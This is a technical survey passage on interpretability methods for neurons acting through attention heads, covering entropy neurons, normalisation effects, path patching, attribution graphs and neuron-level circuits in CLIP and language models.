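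In language models, a neuron can nearly switch a head off. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied heads that put most of their attention on the marker at the beginning of a text. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector that the head writes from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker therefore writes almost nothing. To find neurons that might cause this, Gurnee and colleagues computed

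$$h_n=w^{\top}W_Q^{\top}k_{\text{start}},$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1 and $k_{\text{start}}$ is the marker's key. A positive score means that the neuron increases attention to the marker.

Of the neurons in layer 4, number 3594 scored highest for one head in layer 5. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its contribution from that head's input at the current token, the head attended less to the marker and its output vector became longer. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads off or on. Their experiment shows how these neurons affect a head, but not how much this changes the model's predictions.

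The same kind of score is a useful warning sign in CLIP. If $q^{\top}W_K w$ is large for a later head but the fixed vector $v$ is short, the neuron probably affects where the head attends more than what it writes. One can test this by removing the neuron's vector from the head's queries and keys, but not its values, and comparing the attention weights before and after. Attention is a more sensitive measure here than accuracy because removing one of ten register neurons may not change the predicted class.

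### Normalisation

Layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, so a neuron that writes a long vector shrinks everything else in that token's vector. Holding the standard deviation at its recorded value leaves out this effect.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that works this way in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had one of the longest output vectors in the model but the least specific effect on the logits of any neuron. When they forced its activation higher, the final normalisation divided by a larger number and the logits moved closer together. This spread the probability more evenly over the possible next words but hardly changed the ranking of the correct one. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. They warned that forcing the activation doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on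 ordinary text, and in some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons can have so little effect on the logits despite their long output vectors. In GPT-2 small, a matrix turns the final vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. This matrix maps about a dozen directions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

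Stolfo and colleagues also ablated each neuron twice, replacing its activation with its mean both times. In one run, the final normalisation could respond, which gives the total effect TE on the model's loss. In the other, they kept the scale at its recorded value, which gives the direct effect DE. The share of the effect that depends on normalisation is

$$1-\frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the six entropy neurons they selected, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of it. They used the share of the effect that passes through the scale, rather than the size of that effect, because a neuron can write a long vector, and so change the scale, while mainly raising the logit of one word.

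A method that combines direct and second-order effects would miss these neurons. They are in the last layer, so they have no second-order effect, and their direct effect at a fixed scale is close to zero.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's varying standard deviations in GPT-2 models with constants and fine-tuned the models to adapt. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they work through normalisation. The change raised GPT-2 XL's loss by only about 0.03, so these models can evidently do without this mechanism with only slightly worse predictions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in language models before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain why the models' confidence differs between the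 two stages.

Another finding fits the 2024 account less well. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters changes whether a model relies on its prompt or on knowledge from training. Rescaling all logits by a common factor can't change which word scores highest. If the models' top answers changed, these neurons must do more than adjust confidence, and the paper leaves open why they have this effect.

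Baroni and colleagues also measured how much error a fixed scale introduces. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, the direct effect computed with the recorded scale differed from the measured one by 49% of the average effect. This error mostly affects the model's confidence and leaves the ranking of words almost unchanged, because letting the scale change only multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from a constant shift.

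The last normalisation therefore hardly matters for zero-shot classification with CLIP. The normalisations before the attention layers matter more because each token has its own standard deviation. Suppose a patch with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.6 to the score of "goose" through a later head. If a neuron writes a vector to that patch that raises the standard deviation to 10, the patch adds only 0.06, assuming the attention weights stay the same.

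A similar effect may contribute to a result from Jiang and colleagues. They moved the register neurons' activations onto patches that contained misleading text, and the share of images on which the text fooled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text in the image worked about as well, at 7.6%. However, moving the activations also changes the attention weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from normalisation. One could test this by repeating the intervention with the recorded standard deviations.

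### Later neurons and chains of heads

Let $u$ be the input weights of a neuron in a later layer. An earlier neuron that writes $p_i w$ changes the later neuron's input on the same token by $p_i\,\langle u,w\rangle$, again ignoring normalisation. Suppose this raises the input from −1 to 2. After the GELU, the later neuron's activation rises from −0.16 to 1.95. If that neuron writes toward "yacht" and a head passes this on, the second-order calculation counts the whole contribution as the later neuron's and none of it as the earlier neuron's, although the later neuron would have been almost inactive without the earlier one.

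This could explain why early layers of ViT-B-32 have small second-order effects. An early neuron might respond to a curve or a texture that is useful mainly as input for later neurons.

Register neurons are an example of one neuron driving another. When Jiang and colleagues intervened on neurons in layer 5 or earlier of OpenCLIP, the activations of neurons in layer 6 changed. The path goes from an early neuron to a later one and then to the attention weights, and the second-order formula omits both steps.

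Some evidence from language models also suggests that early neurons matter. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if neurons in models trained from different random starting points respond to the same inputs. They found that 1 to 5% of neurons qualify. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablated such neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured the change in the model's predictions. The results suggest that universal neurons in early layers are particularly important. The paper also reports that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. This is surprising if they make up most of the network, and it needs independent confirmation. Ablating a neuron removes its effects through every route, so these results don't show which routes the early neurons use.

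A path can also run from attention heads to a neuron. When a text repeats itself, induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the same continuation. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that the activation of one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small changed considerably on the second occurrence. Limiting the activation to its average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident.

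They then made three induction heads attend only to the first token of the text, which stops them from detecting repetition. The entropy neuron's activation fell nearly to its level on text that didn't repeat. An earlier neuron that contributes to these heads could therefore change the model's confidence through the entropy neuron. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads act on the entropy neuron directly or through other components. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that Stolfo and colleagues tested only exact repetitions and short repeated phrases, so the link may not hold when a model combines retrieved text with what it learned in training.

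Chains of heads are easier to measure. One can ablate the neuron while holding all attention weights, later MLP outputs and standard deviations at their recorded values. The rest of the network is then linear, so the change in the output is exactly the sum of the direct effect, the second-order effect and the effects of all chains of two or more heads. Subtracting the direct and second-order effects leaves the effect of the chains. For a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B-32, these chains all have two heads, because only two attention layers follow.

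### Interactions between neurons

With the attention weights fixed, the combined second-order effect of two neurons is always the sum of their separate effects, but in the actual network one neuron may determine whether another fires. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest an example from their attempt to use misleading images to make CLIP mistake a bird for a frog. A neuron that writes toward "dog" might have stayed inactive because another neuron was writing toward "frog", which would make the attack less effective than the neurons' separate descriptions predict.

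A researcher could test this hypothesis by removing the "frog" neuron's output on images where it fires and checking whether the "dog" neuron's activation rises. The "frog" neuron has to be in an earlier layer than the "dog" neuron, because neurons in the same layer compute their activations in parallel from the same input.

Two neurons can also interact without either changing the other's activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium has a counterpart one layer earlier whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). As a simplified example with invented lengths, suppose the two vectors are exactly opposite and each has length 10, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to them and also has length 10. The two neurons cancel, so the total length is 10. Removing either one raises it to 14.1, and normalisation then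 shrinks all the logits by 29%, but removing both changes nothing.

For any output score, the interaction between neurons $A$ and $B$ is

$$\Delta_{A,B}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change after ablating the neurons in its subscript. If the neurons act independently, this is zero. There are 4.7 million pairs of neurons in a layer of ViT-B-32, so in practice one would test only likely pairs. Good candidates are neurons with opposite output vectors, or an earlier neuron whose output vector has a large inner product with a later neuron's input weights.

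### A staged check

One can measure the omitted routes by ablating a neuron several times, letting more of the network respond each time. Every ablation should use the same replacement for the neuron's activation, such as its mean at each token position.

1. Compute the direct and second-order effects of the replacement. Both are linear in the activation, so put the difference $p_i-\bar p_i$ into the formulas in place of $p_i$.
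2. Ablate the neuron and rerun the later layers with the attention weights, later MLP outputs and standard deviations at their recorded values.
3. Repeat the ablation and let the attention weights change.
4. Ablate the neuron and let everything change.

Step 2 minus step 1 gives the effect of chains of heads. Step 3 minus step 2 gives the effect of changes in the attention weights. Step 4 minus step 3 gives the combined effect of later MLPs and normalisation. An extra run in which the standard deviations can change but the MLP outputs can't would separate the MLP effect from the normalisation effect.

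The table shows invented results for three neurons. Each number is how far the score of "boat" falls when the neuron is ablated.

| Step | Neuron X | Neuron Y | Neuron Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct and second-order effects | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2. Ablation, attention fixed | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 3. Ablation, attention free | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4. Full ablation | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

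The second-order effect captures most of neuron X's contribution through the heads. In the last step, later MLPs and normalisation offset 0.60 of its contribution, which may be self-repair. Neuron Y behaves like a register neuron. Almost all of its effect appears when the attention weights can change, so a description based on its second-order direction would be misleading. Neuron Z behaves as expected for an early neuron that later neurons depend on, since 0.90 of its 1.10 effect appears only in the last step.

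These differences depend on the order in which we release the parts. Suppose a later head gives a patch a weight of 0.8, and the patch would add 2.0 to the score of "boat" at a weight of 1. The head then adds 1.6. Ablating an earlier neuron lowers the weight to 0.3 and, through a later MLP, lowers the amount the patch would add at full weight from 2.0 to 0.5. The head now adds 0.15.

| Order | Loss from attention | Loss from the MLP | Total |
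|---|---|---|---|
| Release attention first | 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.00 | 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Release the MLP first | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.20 | 1.45 |

Attention accounts for 69% of the loss in one order and 17% in the other. Both figures are valid, because the weight and the value multiply each other and the loss they cause together can't be assigned to either one alone. One should therefore report the order used or average over all orders, which here gives 0.625 for attention and 0.825 for the MLP. If attention, MLPs and normalisation are treated as three separate parts, eight ablated runs cover every combination, which is enough to compute the result for every order.

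The differences are best computed as vectors for each image before averaging their lengths or their effects on particular scores. Otherwise, a neuron that raises a score on some images and lowers it on others could seem to do nothing. The same measurements on random neurons from the same layer show how large a difference to expect by chance. Neurons that work together, such as the register neurons, should also be ablated as a group, because the others may keep the attention pattern in place when only one is missing.

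The check could also help explain why ordinary ablation of layer 9 in ViT-B-32 lowers accuracy less than removing only the layer's second-order effects. Running the intermediate steps for the whole layer would show whether the difference arises when attention, later MLPs or normalisation are allowed to change.

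## Tracing neurons through attention in language models

Applying the second-order formula to a language model requires three changes. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a token's final state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, replaces CLIP's projection $P$. The last token of the prompt replaces the class token, because the model predicts the next token from that position. Finally, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

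For a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, and with normalisation left out, the second-order effect of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ becomes

$$\phi_n^l(x)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{T,i}^{l',h}(x)\,p_i^{l,n}(x)\Big)\,W_U\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n},$$

where $a_{T,i}^{l',h}$ is the weight with which the last token attends to token $i$. The result has one entry per vocabulary token, which is the amount the neuron adds to that token's logit. The neuron's direct effect is $p_T^{l,n}(x)\,W_U\,w^{l,n}$, which depends only on its activation on the last token. If a neuron fires only on an earlier token, it can affect the prediction only through attention.

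Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a neuron has an activation of 2 on "Dallas" and 0 everywhere else. A later head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6, and its fixed vector has an entry of 1.5 for "Austin" and 0.5 for "Houston". The weighted activation is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the neuron adds 1.8 to the logit of "Austin" and 0.6 to that of "Houston". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Here the difference increases by 1.2 in favor of "Austin", which multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Houston" by about 3.3.

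Describing a neuron in words takes less work in a language model than in CLIP. Each entry already belongs to a token, so one can list the tokens with the highest and lowest entries instead of searching a pool of texts. However, this list will describe the neuron poorly if its output is mainly input for later layers.

### Which CLIP findings carry over

No published study seems to have measured the second-order effects of individual neurons in a language model. We therefore don't know whether each neuron has a large effect on only a few inputs, or whether one direction approximates its effect well.

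One direction may not be enough for a neuron in a language model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 480 heads come after a neuron in layer 16 (counting from 0), compared with 24 for a layer-9 neuron in ViT-B-32. One direction would work well if those heads' weighted activations rose and fell together, but in text this depends on which earlier words each head attends to. To test this, one could repeat the CLIP ablations and one-direction replacements on a language model and measure how much worse it predicts ordinary text. A test of sparsity would have to count predictions instead of images, because a language model makes a prediction after every token and a neuron that fires on "Dallas" can affect every later prediction.

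The third CLIP finding, that direct effects barely vary, does not hold for many neurons in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found a large family of neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 models that directly raise or lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. The neurons that lower logits are usually in later layers than those that raise them.

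Whole MLP layers can have large direct effects too. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that require an end year later than a given start year. The researchers replaced an MLP layer's contribution with its value on sentences with a different start year, so they measured only what varies with the input. Layer 10's direct contribution was 56%. Layer 9's was 28%, about the same as its indirect contribution of 32%. These figures cover one task and no single neurons, but they are reason enough to report direct effects alongside second-order effects in a language model.

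Later MLPs can also change a signal considerably after a head has written it. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models choose between numbers, researchers changed the output of an attention component in layer 33 and measured the margin between the answers 7 and 5. The change contributed almost the same amount directly to this margin in two contexts, 0.022 and 0.023 nats. After the later layers responded, however, the margin moved by 0.153 nats in the first context and 0.034 in the second. Counting only the heads' direct effect on the logits would have missed most of the total effect in the first context and about a third in the second.

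### Path expansion and path patching

The formula for language models has its origin in the work of Elhage and colleagues, who introduced path expansion for models with attention layers but no MLPs. In a model with one attention layer, let $x_i$ mark which vocabulary token is at position $i$, and let $W_E$ turn it into its initial vector. The logits at the last position are

$$W_U\Big(W_E\,x_T+\sum_{h,i}a_{T,i}^{h}\,W_{VO}^{h}\,W_E\,x_i\Big)=W_UW_E\,x_T+\sum_{h,i}a_{T,i}^{h}\,\big(W_U\,W_{VO}^{h}\,W_E\big)\,x_i.$$

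The left side describes the model layer by layer, and the right side is a sum of complete paths from a token to the logits. The path that passes through no head depends only on the current token, so it can represent only how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A path through a head lets an earlier token change which token is likely to come next. The second-order formula has the same structure, except that its paths start at a neuron, with $p_i\,w$ replacing the token's initial vector $W_E\,x_i$.

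Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. Their expansion is exact for given attention weights, but it can't trace a signal through a non-linear layer. Path patching traces signals through these layers by intervening on the network and rerunning it.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to find the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. To measure how a sending head affects a receiving component:

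1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, recompute the MLPs and normalisations, and save what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with the saved value in the receiver, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logits is the effect of the path.

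The frozen heads block every route that passes through another head on the way to the receiver. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect here includes some routes that the direct effect of a CLIP neuron leaves out. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) generalized the method to state and test claims about which routes matter. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this version treats the network as an arbitrary graph and can patch any number of paths.

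In path patching, the effects of separate paths don't necessarily sum to their combined effect. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its input is −1 plus 0.8 from each of two paths, so it outputs 0.6. Blocking either path brings the input to −0.2 and the output to 0, a loss of 0.6. Blocking both also lowers the output by 0.6, but the separate losses sum to 1.2. In an additive path sum, each term is a fixed share of the output, so separate effects always sum to the combined effect, but only because the sum excludes non-linear steps like this one.

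The two methods agree if the patched path has no such steps. The restricted ablation that reproduces a CLIP neuron's second-order effect is this kind of path patching.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the additive sum and still followed signals through MLPs by replacing the MLP neurons with learned features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

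Some methods that use transcoders hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values for a given prompt, and add the transcoder's reconstruction error as a constant. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that combining value paths with transcoders gives an exactly linear graph for a given input.

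An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. The edge from feature $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\pi}u_t^{\top}M_\pi\,d_s,$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation, $d_s$ the vector it writes, and $u_t$ the direction that the target reads. The sum runs over all paths $\pi$ through attention heads and the residual stream, and $M_\pi$ multiplies together the attention weight and OV matrix of every head on the path. (For a feature that writes to several layers, one adds up this expression over those layers.)

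In a language model, the published quantity most similar to a neuron's second-order effect is an edge that runs straight to an output token. Unlike the second-order effect, this edge also includes the direct route and chains of several heads. Routes through later MLPs appear in the graph as a series of edges from feature to feature.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" strengthen features that promote the right letter in the right position, which in turn raise the logit of "DAG". The features for each of these words also have a direct edge to "DAG", mediated only by the value paths of attention heads. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are fixed.

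### How well the graphs match the model

The local version of the model, with its error terms added, reproduces the original logits exactly. This is no evidence for the graph, because the error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used several other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the 18-layer model with features instead of MLPs and no error terms | Same top token on 50% of prompts |
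| Reconstruction error of the MLP outputs, normalised | About 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Haiku |
| Completeness, for one representative graph | 0.80 |
| Replacement score, for the same graph | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablating a feature on later features | 0.72, over 20 prompts |
| Similarity of a disturbance in the local version and in the original, one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8 |

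The first test used only moderately hard prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error term.

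Error terms represent the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. On an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't determine what had triggered the features behind the model's refusal.

The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but the researchers also froze attention weights during these ablations, so the test can't detect a feature that works by changing where heads attend. They also note that such an experiment is almost certain to confirm a single edge, because the edge is itself a linear calculation with the same fixed weights. It is more informative to test whether effects continue as predicted over several steps. The graphs do less well on that test, since discrepancies between the local version and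 the original grow considerably from layer to layer.

### Why a head attends where it does

Tracing a computation with attention weights held fixed can miss its most important part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

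Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by also dividing the attention scores among features. If the stream vectors of the attending token and the token it attends to are sums of features $f_j$ and $g_m$ with activations $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_m$, plus biases and errors, the score contains a term for every pair:

$$\alpha_j\,\beta_m\;f_j^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,g_m.$$

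If the activations are 2 and 3 and the rest of the product is 0.5, the pair adds 3.0 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole contribution, so it should be attributed to the pair. The same expansion would work for neurons, with their output vectors in place of $f_j$ and $g_m$.

Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each edge. Between distant layers there are too many paths to list. With 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five attention layers has $13^5$ or about 370,000 sequences of heads and skipped layers, even before one counts token positions. They avoided this by learning features of the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no path contains more than one head. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge is then

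$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,W_{VO}^{h}\,v_s\big)\,a^h_{t,s},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their vectors, and $a^h_{t,s}$ the attention weight between their tokens. This resembles the split of a CLIP neuron's effect into neuron-head pairs, except that the path ends at a feature in the next layer. The disadvantage is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders.

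In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10% of heads made the model predict common aunts' names instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. They attributed this difference to the Hydra effect.

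Tracing the value path alone can be misleading, as a question about bananas shows. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the deciding features received their input from largely generic features on the word "banana", which didn't explain the different answers. The difference was in which heads carried the signal, as one set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

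These are case studies, with no overall measure of how often the method explains a head's attention. The method also explains attention scores before the softmax, which weights each position relative to all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words, and finding that cause still takes manual inspection.

Other researchers are studying the same problem with different methods. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional signals between tokens that cause a head to attend. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for examining a head across many texts, since its role on one prompt may not be its usual one.

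### A return to neurons

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. They also compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, setting all but the most active neurons to zero, and the neurons did worse on every measure.

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that such comparisons underrate neurons. Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by activation, but a very active neuron may have little influence on the output. Other studies used the MLP's output channels, each of which mixes all the layer's neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output channels.

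Arora and colleagues estimate a neuron's influence with a method called RelP, which holds attention weights and normalisation scales fixed and treats each later neuron's non-linearity as multiplication by a fixed number. An ordinary backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then estimates the effect of every neuron at once. Unlike the second-order effect, this estimate includes routes through later neurons.

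They tested it on the choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked, replaced the others with their averages, and evaluated the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size. The evaluation used the original model, where attention could respond to the ablation, so it was a more demanding check than one with frozen attention.

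Sparsity here means that few neurons matter for a given task, whereas in CLIP it means that each neuron matters on few images. The 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the attention heads remained in place throughout. The task is also a simple grammatical choice between two words.

Arora and colleagues also computed edges between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they compared a version that included routes through other neurons with one that blocked them, leaving only the residual stream and the value paths of attention heads. The blocked version did better, and 10% of the possible edges preserved over 80% of the model's preference. The same calculation, applied to edges that end at a logit, would give the sum of a neuron's direct effect, its second-order effect and its effect through chains of heads. Separating out the paths through exactly one head would provide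 the missing test of second-order effects in a language model.

As a further test, the researchers traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

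Changing only the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of the capital for most of 50 such questions. This intervention affects every route from the neuron, so it doesn't show how much of the neuron's influence passes through attention.
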